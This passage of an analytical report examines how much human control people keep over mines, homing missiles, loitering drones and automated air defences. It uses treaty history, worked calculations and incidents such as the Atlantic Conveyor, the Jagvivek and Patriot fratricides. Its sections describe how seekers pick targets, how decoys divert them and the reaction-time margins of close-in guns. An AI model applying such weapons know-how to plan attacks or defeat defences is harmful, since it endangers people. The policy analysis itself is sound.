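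Without the override, Spider meets the strict reading, but it is less certain that its operator has meaningful control. A signal from a tripwire shows that something moved the wire, which could be an enemy patrol, a shepherd or an animal. An operator with no camera and no one watching the ground is in much the same position as Article 36's imagined operator, who presses a button each time a light comes on. To do better, a unit has to observe the area by other means, because the munition cannot do so itself.

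Spider shows that engineers can redesign at least one kind of mine to satisfy a strict rule, but the redesign gives up much of what made mines attractive. An ordinary mine needs no radio link that an enemy might jam, no batteries to recharge and nobody awake at a control station. In a memo of 2 December 2025, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense now uses), lists reduced manpower among the benefits of mines (Department of War, 2025). He also tells the services to consider systems that soldiers can activate remotely when a threat appears and switch off when it has passed. Such a system would give a person more control than a buried mine does but less than Spider does, because the victim could still set it off while it is on.

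### Casualties before and after the ban

*Working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2025) reports that anti-personnel mines killed or injured an estimated 24,000 people a year in the late 1980s, most of them civilians. It credits the mine ban treaty with the destruction of over 55 million stockpiled mines and a fall in casualties of more than 75% since their peak in the late 1990s. The destroyed mines can no longer injure anyone, but some wars also ended in those years, so the treaty probably does not deserve all of the credit.

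Casualties have begun to rise again. Landmine Monitor's *Civilian Landmine Casualties Escalate* (2025), a release from the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, reports 6,279 casualties for 2024. The campaign's next annual report, *Landmine Monitor 2026*, counted 6,929 for 2025, about 10% more and the highest total since 2020. At least 1,955 of the 2025 casualties died, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). Some 84% were civilians, and half of those civilians were children, according to the Associated Press report *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (ABC News, 2026).

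Myanmar and Syria account for just over half of the 2025 casualties. Myanmar, where the army and its opponents both lay mines, had 1,891. Syria had 1,602, up more than 50%, after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024 and large numbers of civilians went home. Many of them came across weapons that fighters had left behind from a war that was largely over. The totals include other unexploded munitions, such as shells that failed to go off, so they overstate the harm from mines alone. They may also miss people whose injuries nobody recorded.

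### Five states leave

In March 2025, ministers from Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, and Finland's prime minister took the same position in April. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, reports that all five gave formal notice between 27 June and 20 August, which started the six-month wait before withdrawal takes effect. The Baltic states left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland on 20 February. All five cited the threat from Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used mines widely in Ukraine.

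Poland and Finland are now preparing to use anti-personnel mines. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, wants to be able to mine the country's eastern border within 48 hours, and Poland will make anti-personnel mines for the first time since the Cold War (Erling, Florkiewicz and Charlish, 2026, *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit*). Finland plans to buy one million mines for €100 million, with production starting in 2028 (Zaghloul, 2026, *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*).

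Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not let a state withdraw while it is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. In a statement quoted by Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), Ukraine's foreign ministry argues that Russia's mass use of mines has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor". The other parties replied in December that the treaty does not allow suspension. The 2026 *Landmine Monitor* found that Ukraine, Russia, Myanmar, North Korea and Iran had all been using anti-personnel mines.

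American policy has changed with each recent president. In 2020 the White House cancelled a rule against using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula, saying the rule could put American troops at "a severe disadvantage". The Biden administration restored the limit in 2022, but sent such mines to Ukraine in 2024. Hegseth removed it again in a memo of December 2025, calling mines a "force multiplier" in a dangerous period. Until the secretary signs a new policy, the memo allows senior regional commanders to approve the use of mines anywhere in the world. Every mine must still destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup. This requirement also covers mines that soldiers lay by hand, which makes it stricter than Amended Protocol II.

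The ICRC objects that the departing states treat the ban as a peacetime rule, even though the law of war is meant to apply during war. The states' reasons for leaving concern Russia's army, not any improvement in a mine's ability to distinguish soldiers from civilians, so the case against the weapon is as strong as it was in 1997. The withdrawals cannot explain the casualties of 2025, because the first took effect only in the last days of that year.

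The withdrawals do support the critic's forecast that states will not keep a strict rule once they feel threatened. But Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in the treaty, and 162 states remain bound by it. The five that left are still parties to Amended Protocol II, which regulates mines. Poland may now lay victim-activated mines, but it must fence and watch the minefield or use mines that expire. That rule is weaker than the one Poland gave up, but it still forbids an army to scatter long-lived anti-personnel mines across open country and leave.

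## Fire-and-forget missiles: from following a chosen target to searching for one

Unlike a mine, a missile is active for minutes or at most hours, and whoever fires it usually wants to hit one particular ship, aircraft or vehicle. Most missiles are therefore easier than mines to reconcile with a human control standard. The harder cases are missiles whose sensors cannot detect the target at launch. Such a missile flies to where the target is expected to be and strikes what its sensor detects there, which may be something else.

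The problem predates missiles. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) trace guided weapons back to the Wren, a German torpedo of the Second World War. It ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and steered towards the noise of a propeller. A submarine crew fired it at a ship they had already found, and the microphones corrected their aim. But the microphones responded to any loud propeller nearby, so crews had to dive and go quiet after firing in case the torpedo homed in on their own submarine.

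### Lock-on before and after launch

In lock-on before launch, the missile's sensor detects the target while the missile is still on its launcher. For example, a fighter pilot points a heat-seeking missile at an enemy aircraft, and a tone in the headset signals that the sensor has picked up the hot engine. After the pilot fires, the missile steers to keep that hot spot in the centre of its view. The pilot knows which aircraft the missile is following at launch and is often close enough to watch it hit. But if the target drops a burning flare, the sensor can follow the flare instead of the aircraft the pilot chose.

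Lock-on after launch is used against targets beyond the range of the missile's small sensor. A larger radar on a ship or aircraft first measures the target's position, course and speed. The crew decides to attack, and a computer works out where the target will be when the missile gets there. The missile flies most of the way with its sensor off, tracking its position by measuring its own movements. At a point set before launch, the sensor switches on and scans ahead. It locks on to an object that fits the target profile, and the missile steers into it.

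After their last measurement before launch, or their last update to the missile if it has a radio link, the crew rely on a forecast. The glossary of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), uses the term "acquisition basket" for the space that the sensor covers when it switches on. The crew must time and aim the shot so that only the chosen target is in the basket at that moment.

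Heather Roff's survey of more than 230 missiles and bombs appears in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016). She suggests that "detection" often describes what such weapons do more accurately than "selection". She found that some anti-ship missiles can rank several ships, apparently by criteria people set beforehand.

### What each kind of sensor responds to

Radar-guided air-to-air missiles, such as the American AIM-120 and the Russian R-77, carry a small radar for the last part of the flight. This radar responds to an echo from something in the air at roughly the expected distance and closing speed. An airliner or a bomber can produce such an echo. The checks that tell them apart happen in the launching aircraft before the pilot fires. They include the target's height and speed, and a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically.

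Most anti-ship missiles also use radar, and respond to a large echo from the surface of the sea. A freighter may well give a stronger echo than a warship designed to reduce it. Some newer missiles have a narrower target profile. According to gCaptain's *The Wartime Secretary of the Navy*, the American LRASM combines several kinds of sensor to pick out one ship in a convoy or a busy shipping lane. That should reduce the risk to other ships in each attack. But it also lets a navy fire into crowded waters where it would not have risked using an older missile, so the total risk to merchant crews could rise or fall.

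Anti-radiation missiles home in on radars. A receiver in the nose picks up radio pulses and compares their frequency and rhythm with stored patterns. This target profile is narrow because few civilian devices transmit like a missile battery's tracking radar, although some long-range radars serve both an air force and civilian air traffic control. If the crew switches the radar off, older missiles lose the target, while some newer ones continue to the last position they calculated for it.

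Sensor-fuzed munitions attack armoured vehicles from above. Artillery shells such as the Swedish-French BONUS and the German SMArt open over the target area and release two smaller munitions each. These spin as they fall, so their sensors sweep the ground in a spiral. When the readings match its target profile, the munition fires a metal slug through the vehicle's roof. A tank fits the profile, and so might an army lorry or, if the designers set the profile loosely, a bus with a warm engine. Each munition can search an area only about 200 metres across before it reaches the ground. Scharre and Horowitz argue that a crew must know of a specific group of vehicles before firing, because the weapon would otherwise almost certainly find nothing.

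### How far a ship can go in seven minutes

The early air-launched version of the Harpoon, an American anti-ship missile in service since the 1970s, has a range of 120 km, according to the Washington think tank CSIS. A missile flying at 290 metres per second would take 120,000 ÷ 290 ≈ 414 seconds, or just under seven minutes, to cover that distance. A warship moving at 15 metres per second, about 29 knots, can travel 6.2 km in that time. If the ship may have turned in any direction since launch, it could be anywhere in a circle of that radius, which has an area of π × 6.2² ≈ 121 square kilometres, about twice the size of Manhattan.

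The area where the ship could be grows with the square of the time since anyone last measured its position. Firing from half the distance reduces the area to a quarter. If the measurement was already ten minutes old at launch, the radius grows to about 15 km and the area to more than 700 square kilometres.

How often the missile hits the wrong ship depends on how many other ships are in the circle. Suppose that it always hits a ship, and is equally likely to lock on to any ship there. With one other ship in the circle, it hits the wrong one half the time, and with two, two times in three. If other ships are scattered at random, with an average of *n* in the circle, the chance of a wrong hit is 1 − (1 − e⁻ⁿ)/*n*. The table applies this formula to a quiet sea, with one other ship per 1,000 square kilometres, and a busy one, with one per 50.

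| Shot | Area the target may be in | Wrong hit, quiet sea | Wrong hit, busy sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km, fresh position | 30 km² | 1.5% | 25% |
| 120 km, fresh position | 121 km² | 6% | 62% |
| 120 km, position ten minutes old | 726 km² | 29% | 93% |

The same missile, with the same sensor and software, is fairly discriminating in the top left of the table and close to useless in the bottom right. A rule that classified the weapon by its technology would have to treat both cases alike.

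Real crews do better than these figures. A warship seldom turns round as soon as it is fired on, so its most likely position is straight ahead on its old course, and the crew can limit the search to the water around that point. *A User Manual for the Harpoon Shipboard Simulator* (McFarlane, 1996) lists the settings available to Australian operators. They choose when the seeker, the missile's homing sensor, switches on, and whether it searches a large, medium or small area. They can also select a mode for when they know only the target's direction and not its distance. A small search area protects other ships but makes a miss more likely, so operators have a military reason to choose a larger one.

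McFarlane warns that the missile's effectiveness is particularly sensitive to the data it receives at launch. Australia had no suitable range and live shots were expensive, so crews needed a simulator to learn how that data affects the missile. The simulator lets them enter up to six contacts and classify each as a valid target, no target, a jammer or a decoy, but it has no category for civilian ships. This fairly reflects how a radar seeker works, because a freighter that returns a large enough echo registers as a valid target.

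A crew can check for bystanders before firing, but bystanders move too. A freighter at half the warship's speed covers 3 km during the flight. To be sure no such ship can enter the circle, the crew would need to know about everything within about 9 km of the target, an area of about 270 square kilometres.

### The *Atlantic Conveyor*, 1982

On 25 May 1982, during the Falklands War, Argentine naval aircraft fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at a group of British ships that included the aircraft carriers *Hermes* and *Invincible*. The missiles struck the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a container ship that the British government had requisitioned to carry helicopters and supplies, and twelve people died.

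The British ships had fired chaff, clouds of metallic strips that produce false radar echoes. A minister's written answer to Parliament, recorded in Hansard as *HC Deb 25 April 1983 vol 41 cc264-5W* (1983), says the missiles failed to acquire a warship and locked on to the *Atlantic Conveyor*, "which was at the edge of their search area". An online history of the ship, *Atlantic Conveyor*, gives a more detailed reconstruction, in which the missiles first went for the chaff, passed it, and scanned again. *Hermes* was then pointing towards them and the *Atlantic Conveyor* had turned almost side-on, so the container ship gave the larger echo. The reconstruction is an informed guess, but it fits the minister's account and the way such seekers work.

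The Argentine pilots may have done everything a human control standard could require at launch. According to a companion page, *The Exocet Threat*, French technicians had helped set the missiles to look mainly for carrier-sized ships. The pilots had a target on their radar and chose to attack it. The result differed from their choice because the enemy used decoys after the pilots had lost all influence over the missiles. Decoys are a lawful and routine defence, so anyone who fires such a missile at a warship should expect them.

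Whether the missiles hit what the pilots had chosen depends on how the choice is described. The minister said the pilots had fired at the battle group, but the Ministry of Defence's *Falklands*, the archive entry for a report from *Hermes* that day, gives *Hermes* as the target. If the target was the group, the missiles struck a ship in or near it, but if it was *Hermes*, they struck the wrong ship. The *Atlantic Conveyor* was a lawful target either way because it was carrying military helicopters for the campaign. A hospital ship in the same place, with the same radar echo, would probably have been hit too.

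One remedy is to make a missile stop searching if it doesn't find its target at the first attempt. The ICRC notes that some missiles destroy or deactivate themselves when they find no target. This keeps the strike closer to what a person chose, but it also helps the defender, because a single successful decoy is enough to defeat the missile. Attackers therefore have a reason to prefer missiles that search again.

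### The *Jagvivek*, 1988

The second case happened during an exercise off Hawaii, with no enemy or decoys involved. On 12 December 1988 an F/A-18 from the American carrier *Constellation* fired an unarmed Harpoon at an old hulk. The missile hit the *Jagvivek*, an Indian freighter bound for Singapore, and killed a crewman. According to the navy's statement in Deseret News' *Navy missile accidentally hits Indian merchant ship, killing 1* (1988), the jet had fired close enough to the freighter's path "for the missile's seeker to guide on it instead of the original target".

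The Los Angeles Times' *Freighter in Restricted Waters When Hit by Missile, Navy Says* (1988) reports both the navy's and the captain's accounts of how the *Jagvivek* came to be there. The navy said the ship was in closed waters. It had given notice of the exercise four days earlier and broadcast radio warnings. A spokesman added that crews normally survey the area thoroughly before firing. The captain, P. M. Mirchandani, said he had been steering a course the navy gave him, and that the missile range had told him 40 minutes before the impact that he was clear of the danger area.

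Both accounts could be true. A freighter travelling at 15 knots covers more than 18 km in 40 minutes, so an accurate message about its position would have been out of date by the time the missile arrived. The aircraft fired from beyond visual range of both the hulk and the freighter, so the pilot could not have noticed the mistake by eye.

As far as the navy's statement shows, the missile worked as designed. It flew to the right area, switched on its seeker, found a large ship and hit it. Better reliability would not have saved the crewman, because the user was wrong about what was in the area and the missile could not correct that mistake. When a weapon locks on after launch, the user's control over the result is limited by how accurately they know what is in the area. Here the user was wrong even in a closed stretch of ocean in peacetime. A crew in a war would usually know less, and would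 be firing at a target trying to mislead them.

A similar accident happened in the Gulf of Oman in May 2020. Dahlgren (2020) reports in *Iran Sinks Warship, Kills 19 in Friendly Fire Incident* that an Iranian frigate fired an anti-ship missile at a practice target and hit the *Konarak*, the support ship that had put the target in the water and stayed too close to it. At least 19 sailors died. A few such accidents are weak evidence of how often these missiles go astray, since nobody publishes the number of uneventful shots.

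### From a known radar to any radar

In all these attacks a person had a target in mind, even if the missile hit something else. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon that Turkey, South Korea, India and China have bought, needs no specific target when it is launched. Its crew launches it towards an area where enemy radars may be operating. The Harpy then flies a search pattern, and if it detects a radar that fits its target profile, it dives into the radar.

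Scharre and Horowitz compare the Harpy with the HARM, an American anti-radiation missile. Both weapons home in on radar signals, and the Harpy's sensor need not be more sophisticated. The HARM has a range of 90 km and a top speed of over 1,200 km/h, so it flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy has a range of up to 500 km and flies at no more than 185 km/h, so covering its full range takes at least 2.7 hours, some 36 times as long. The HARM has to be aimed at a radar that its crew already knows about, because it would run out of fuel before finding one. The Harpy can stay in the air and wait for a radar that nobody knew was there, including one that was switched off at launch.

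A radar that belongs to an air defence battery is a military objective wherever it stands, so the extra time does little harm to distinction. It does make proportionality harder to judge, because a radar on a lorry can move many kilometres in two and a half hours and start transmitting next to a block of flats. The crew of a HARM can consider who lives near a known location, while the crew of a Harpy can only consider who lives anywhere in the search area.

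The discarded anti-ship Tomahawk shows even more clearly that navies can use similar sensors in different ways. The reference entry *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk* describes its radar guidance system as very similar to the Harpoon's. The crew fired the missile in the general direction of a ship. Some distance short of the expected position, it began to weave from side to side, checking for enemy radar signals and scanning with its own radar. The Harpoon, with nearly the same seeker, flew to a forecast position, while this Tomahawk searched for its target over a wide stretch of sea.

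Scharre and Horowitz distinguish homing missiles from searching ones by whether they are useful without a known target. A homing missile has little fuel and a narrow field of view, so it is wasted unless a person knows of a specific target, and they expect armed forces to fire it only at specific targets. This is a sensible account of normal practice, but soldiers sometimes accept waste. In the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO crews fired HARMs at suspected radar sites in advance, so that a missile would already be in the air if a radar came on. The argument also depends on the missile's limits, and engineers keep extending range and endurance. A homing missile that could stay up for half an hour would be useful without a known target, and there is no clear point between five minutes and thirty at which the person stops choosing the target.

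A control standard can still use the difference. After a launch, an investigator could establish from mission data how long the missile was in the air, what area it covered, and whether the crew knew of a particular target, without having to decide whether the weapon "selected" anything. These facts also matter to lawyers. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, treats an operator who picked the target beforehand differently from one who set only a category of target.

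### Drones that finish the attack alone

The war in Ukraine has brought the older kind of homing to very cheap weapons. Both armies use large numbers of small explosive drones that a pilot steers by live video. Jammers often cut the radio link in the last few hundred metres, and hills or buildings block the signal as the drone descends. Terminal guidance is meant to steer the drone to its target when this happens. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and a small computer on the drone stores the patch of image inside the mark. The computer then searches for that patch in each new frame and steers towards it, even if the link is lost. Ukrainian units were using such drones in combat by 2025, and in July of that year the company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply 33,000 guidance kits for Ukraine.

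This gives the operator control close to that of lock-on before launch, except that the lock happens in flight. It compares well even with the fighter pilot's missile, because the drone pilot sees a picture of the target rather than just an echo, and sees it seconds before the strike. At 100 km/h a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, whereas the anti-ship missile flies for seven minutes. A person approves each target at nearly the moment of attack, so the weapon more or less satisfies even the strict reading.

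If the link has failed, neither the pilot nor anyone else can call off the drone when a soldier climbs out of the marked vehicle with raised hands, or when the tracker slips from a tank to the ambulance beside it. Eighteen seconds is a short time for either to happen, but pilots will want to hand over earlier as jamming spreads, and each extra kilometre of flight adds 36 seconds.

### Reports of drones that search

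A drone that can follow a marked vehicle needs only a camera, a computer and software that compares images. If the software can also recognise vehicles in general, the pilot no longer has to mark a target. The ICRC wrote in 2016 that some remotely operated weapons might need only a software upgrade to attack by themselves. It also listed loitering munitions, such as the Israeli Harop and the American Switchblade, that could either be operated remotely or attack by themselves.

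Reports that armed forces have taken this step are harder to assess. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya said that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones used there in 2020 were programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of them had killed anyone in that mode, and the manufacturer's head said that an operator has to approve each strike. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could find and choose targets by itself. The service had examined the drone's components, which included a compact computer built for image recognition.

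A powerful computer in the wreckage shows what a drone could do, but not whether, on its last flight, it was searching for any vehicle or following one that a pilot had marked. The two modes may differ by one setting, and the crash may have destroyed the record of it. Ukraine also had an interest in publicising the threat. The reports make it likely that Russia has tried such drones in combat, but they are poor evidence of how many strikes took place without a human choosing the target, or of what those strikes hit.

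Sari expects machine learning to extend autonomous attacks to more kinds of target in more kinds of place. Cameras are a large part of the reason, because developers can train a drone's image software to recognise a tank, but also a pickup truck or a person walking. A Harpy responds to radar pulses, so it finds nothing to attack over a town without radars.

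## Close-in and air defence systems: supervision when there are only seconds to act

A close-in weapon system has an operator at a console who can stop it, whereas most mines are unsupervised and most missiles cannot be recalled after launch. People who accept close-in systems often cite the operator as a reason. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, quote a 2020 paper by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. The campaign thought that the Phalanx gun and Israel's rocket-defence system, Iron Dome, seemed to "function within the bounds of meaningful human control" because they work within tight limits, target munitions instead of people, and allow a person to override them. The override helps only if the operator has enough time and knowledge to use it well.

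### How the Phalanx works

The Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20 mm gun with its own radars, on a mount that bolts to the deck of almost any ship. The U.S. Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* calls it the only deployed close-in weapon that carries out every step from search to kill assessment by itself. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, describes those steps.

The Phalanx's search radar turns 90 times a minute and picks up an incoming missile about 18 km away. The computer starts to track the object and tests whether it is coming closer, whether it could still turn and hit the ship given its heading and speed, and whether its speed falls between a set minimum and maximum. These tests make up the target profile. An object that passes all three gets a priority, and the system can handle up to six at once. The Phalanx doesn't read the coded radio signals that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves,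 so a friendly jet flying fast and straight at the ship could also pass all three tests.

A second radar locks on to the target at roughly half the detection distance. The gun opens fire when the target is 3 or 4 km away. It fires up to 75 rounds a second, a rate that empties a full magazine of 1,550 rounds in about 21 seconds. The radar tracks both the bullets and the missile, and the computer shifts the aim until the two meet. The gun keeps firing until the missile disappears from the radar, or until its speed and direction change so abruptly that it must be breaking up. The gun then moves to the next target or stops.

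The crew can adjust the speed limits beforehand, and built-in stops keep the gun from firing into its own ship. The crew's most important choice is the mode. In manual mode the system does everything up to the shot, then recommends firing and waits for an operator to press the button. In automatic mode it fires without waiting for the operator, who can still stop it.

Leaving the gun on standby also carries a risk. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles into the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The crew had been watching the jet for about an hour, according to Bode and Watts, but the ship's Phalanx was on standby and never fired.

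### How long the crew has

A missile detected at 5 km reaches the ship in about 17 seconds if it flies at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound. At 900 metres per second it takes less than 6 seconds. A ship can detect a missile this late if the missile comes around a headland, or if the radar has trouble distinguishing it from the waves.

The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding, because the bullets need time to reach the missile. According to NavWeaps, the gun is effective out to 1,490 metres and its bullets leave the barrel at 1,113 metres per second, so they take at least 1.3 seconds to cover that distance. The faster missile travels 1.2 km in that time. To hit it at the edge of the effective range, the gun has to open fire when the missile is 2.7 km away, 2.6 seconds after detection. The table gives the same calculation for a slower missile and for the Phalanx's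 full detection range.

| Missile speed | Distance at detection | Missile arrives after | Gun must open fire within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 18.5 km | 62 s | 55 s |
| 300 m/s | 5 km | 17 s | 10 s |
| 900 m/s | 18.5 km | 21 s | 18 s |
| 900 m/s | 5 km | 5.6 s | 2.6 s |

These figures leave out the time the radar needs to lock on and the mount needs to turn, so the real margins are smaller. The gun can still fire after the deadline, but with each second of delay it fires up to 75 fewer rounds and the missile gets 300 or 900 metres closer. A missile that breaks up very near the ship may still shower it with burning debris.

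Suppose an operator needs four seconds to look at each contact, judge it and press the button. That is quick enough in three of the four cases in the table, but too slow against the fast missile detected at 5 km. If three slow missiles appear together at 5 km, the operator approves the third after 12 seconds, two seconds after the gun should have been able to engage it. The strict reading would therefore disable the gun against fast missiles, late detections and salvos, which are mostly what a ship needs a last line of defence for.

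Ships sometimes have to rely on their close-in defences. In January 2024, according to US officials at the time, a missile came within about a mile of the American destroyer *Gravely* in the Red Sea before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. It had been launched by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. At 300 metres per second, a missile covers a mile in just over five seconds.

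Tank crews have even less time. Israel's Trophy system, which has protected tanks since around 2010, uses small radars on the vehicle to detect an incoming rocket or anti-tank missile. A computer works out whether it will hit, and if so, the system fires a burst of metal pellets at it. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away arrives in about half a second, and a person needs roughly a fifth of a second just to press a button when a light comes on. Nobody could meaningfully approve or veto the interception in that time, so the crew controls the system only by switching it on or off. The system targets only projectiles, but the pellets or the exploding rocket can injure the soldiers who often walk beside tanks, or anyone else in the street. The crew therefore has to consider people nearby before turning it on.

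### Whether a veto is control

If the operator does nothing, a defence system does not fire in manual mode but does fire in automatic mode. People under time pressure often do nothing, so the choice of mode can determine whether the system fires. For several close-in systems in automatic mode, including the Dutch Goalkeeper and the Russian Pantsir-S1, Bode and Watts found reports of response times of around six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. They doubt that anyone can deliberate about a target in that time. They add that even a system that formally needs approval may in practice give its operator little more than a brief veto.

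Six seconds is too short for an operator to investigate an unknown contact, but long enough to act on something they already know. If a friendly helicopter is due from the north, the operator can press the stop button as soon as the system starts to track something there. The operator can also cut short a burst at the wrong target. The veto therefore gives the operator control over errors they expect or can see at once, but almost none over an error that takes a minute to discover.

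Even a well-informed operator has reason to hesitate before using the veto. An unnecessary burst on the open sea usually wastes only ammunition, while a mistaken veto may lead to the loss of the ship. An operator who never uses the veto there may be judging the risks correctly, but the same habit would be dangerous close to friendly aircraft or an airport.

Newer weapons can also fire at slower targets, some of which have people on board. The U.S. Navy says that the current Phalanx can engage small boats, helicopters and drones using a camera. Bode and Watts quote marketing material for the Russian AK-630M-2 advertising its use against "enemy manpower" on shore. The argument from speed does not apply to many of these targets. A boat moving at 20 metres per second takes 100 seconds to cover 2 km, so an operator has time to check the camera image and approve the shot.

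### The modes of Patriot and Aegis

Longer-range air defences usually give people more time, but they shoot at crewed aircraft more often. Patriot fires missiles from the ground at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies each one by its flight path and other features, then displays it as a symbol. In semi-automatic mode, the software makes recommendations and the operators decide whether to fire. In automatic mode, once the operators have set the system to "ready", it can fire without further human action. The operators can veto a shot, but often have only seconds to do so.

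Bode and Watts rely heavily on John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot for many years. Hawley points out that operators have few chances to influence an engagement in automatic mode. The army used that mode in both of its wars against Iraq because it considered ballistic missiles too fast for a person to direct each step.

American law has had a human control standard for such systems since 1987. According to Bode and Watts, it forbids missile defences from using lethal force "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Nobody has ever defined an affirmative human decision, and in Hawley's view the army can satisfy the rule with little more than "a warm body" at the console. The rule gives critics of control standards a very good example of an empty one. However, Congress could have written a demanding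 definition for engagements that leave time for a decision, so the example shows the problem with leaving the term undefined, but not that every definition would fail.

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and most American destroyers, connects a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Crews can authorise each launch or let the system fire by itself at contacts that meet rules they entered beforehand. A smaller American system offers the same choice, according to the naval training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*. It either recommends an engagement to operators or, in automatic mode, fires weapons and launches decoys by itself. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) describes the fire control of Sea Sparrow, a ship-defence missile used across NATO, as "manned only to intervene in automatic process".

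The figure of at least 30 countries with supervised automatic defences comes from a 2015 count by Scharre and Horowitz. Bode and Watts cite higher figures, but for different things. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found 89 states with air defence systems in 2017. Another estimate from that year was 2,000 close-in weapons on ships, spread across more than 45 states. The ship weapons are the closest match to what Scharre and Horowitz counted, which suggests that their "at least 30" was a cautious minimum.

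### The study of 28 systems

Bode and Watts wanted to know what human control means in practice in weapons that states already use. They first catalogued 28 air defence systems: 11 close-in weapons, 11 that defend a wider area, and 6 that intercept ballistic missiles. For each system, they recorded which tasks the machine performs and how upgrades have changed those tasks. Where they could, they added response times and the number of targets the system can handle at once. They worked from manufacturers' brochures, government documents and press reports, and warn that these sources may overstate or understate what a system does.

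They then examined four sets of incidents in which air defences shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. As with the stray missiles, these incidents can show how supervision fails but not how often.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried Aegis, was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner Iran Air 655 took off from an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. The captain decided to fire about four minutes after it appeared on radar, and all 290 people on board died. He had heard that the aircraft was descending, as if to attack, while the ship's displays correctly showed it climbing. Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number, and its old number now belonged to an American jet landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen the jet's data.

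On 17 July 2014 a Buk missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed 298 people. The missile came from territory held by pro-Russian separatists. The launch vehicle was apparently operating without the separate radar and command vehicles that normally accompany it. Its crew had no connection to civilian air traffic data and probably mistook the airliner for a Ukrainian military transport. Bode and Watts could not establish which operating mode the crew used.

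On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops in Iraq, an Iranian Tor-M1 unit fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 as it left Tehran, killing 176 people. The unit had received repeated warnings of incoming cruise missiles. According to the Iranian commander, the operator tried to reach superiors for permission, could not get through, and had about ten seconds to decide.

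Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. These were two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion. The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the battery received no friendly identification signal from it. The Patriot crew had about a minute to act, and launched. British investigators found that the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, though they could have been limited to those Iraq was thought to have. The US Army already knew that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft and that its identification equipment performed badly in exercises, but it had still reduced its crews' training and experience because it trusted the automatic mode.

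Bode and Watts conclude from these cases that automation has given operators a job that is both minimal and impossibly hard. Operators have almost nothing to do for hours, so they lose the habit of following the air picture closely. Then they have seconds to find a flaw in software they may not understand. Training often teaches them to trust the system, and combat stress makes careful checking harder. Bode and Watts say that meaningful control requires an operator who understands how the system picks targets and where it tends to fail, knows the situation around it, and can question its output as well as abort.

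More broadly, they argue that states, by using these systems for decades, have come to accept a reduced human role as normal without ever openly deciding to, and that this accepted practice could undermine any treaty requiring meaningful control. A statement they quote from a British minister fits this claim. He told Parliament in 2014 that a human authorises the release of weapons even with Phalanx. The gun can fire by itself in automatic mode, so he can hardly have meant that a person approves each shot.

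### Accidents with the Phalanx

The clearest case of an automatic error occurred on 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, and did little damage. The battleship *Missouri* launched chaff as a decoy. The crew of the nearby frigate *Jarrett* had set its Phalanx to automatic, and the weapon locked on to the chaff and fired. NavWeaps reports that four rounds hit the *Missouri* and hurt nobody. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* reports that the missile alarm was false, because another ship had mistaken smoke on the shore for a launch, but NavWeaps places the burst during a real missile attack the same day. In both accounts, an operator's power to veto did not prevent the burst.

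In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down an American A-6 that was towing a target for gunnery practice. The ship's radar had locked on to the aircraft instead of the target. But the ship's Phalanx gun was under manual control, and the gunnery officer gave the order to fire before the aircraft was clear. Both airmen survived. The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996) reports that a Japanese investigation blamed the gunnery officer and the captain.

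### The *Gettysburg*, 2024

The best-documented recent case occurred in the Red Sea late on 21 December 2024, Greenwich time, when the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two SM-2 missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The first jet's crew ejected just before the missile reached it. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The *Gettysburg*, which belonged to the same carrier group as both jets, had recently shot down Houthi missiles and drones.

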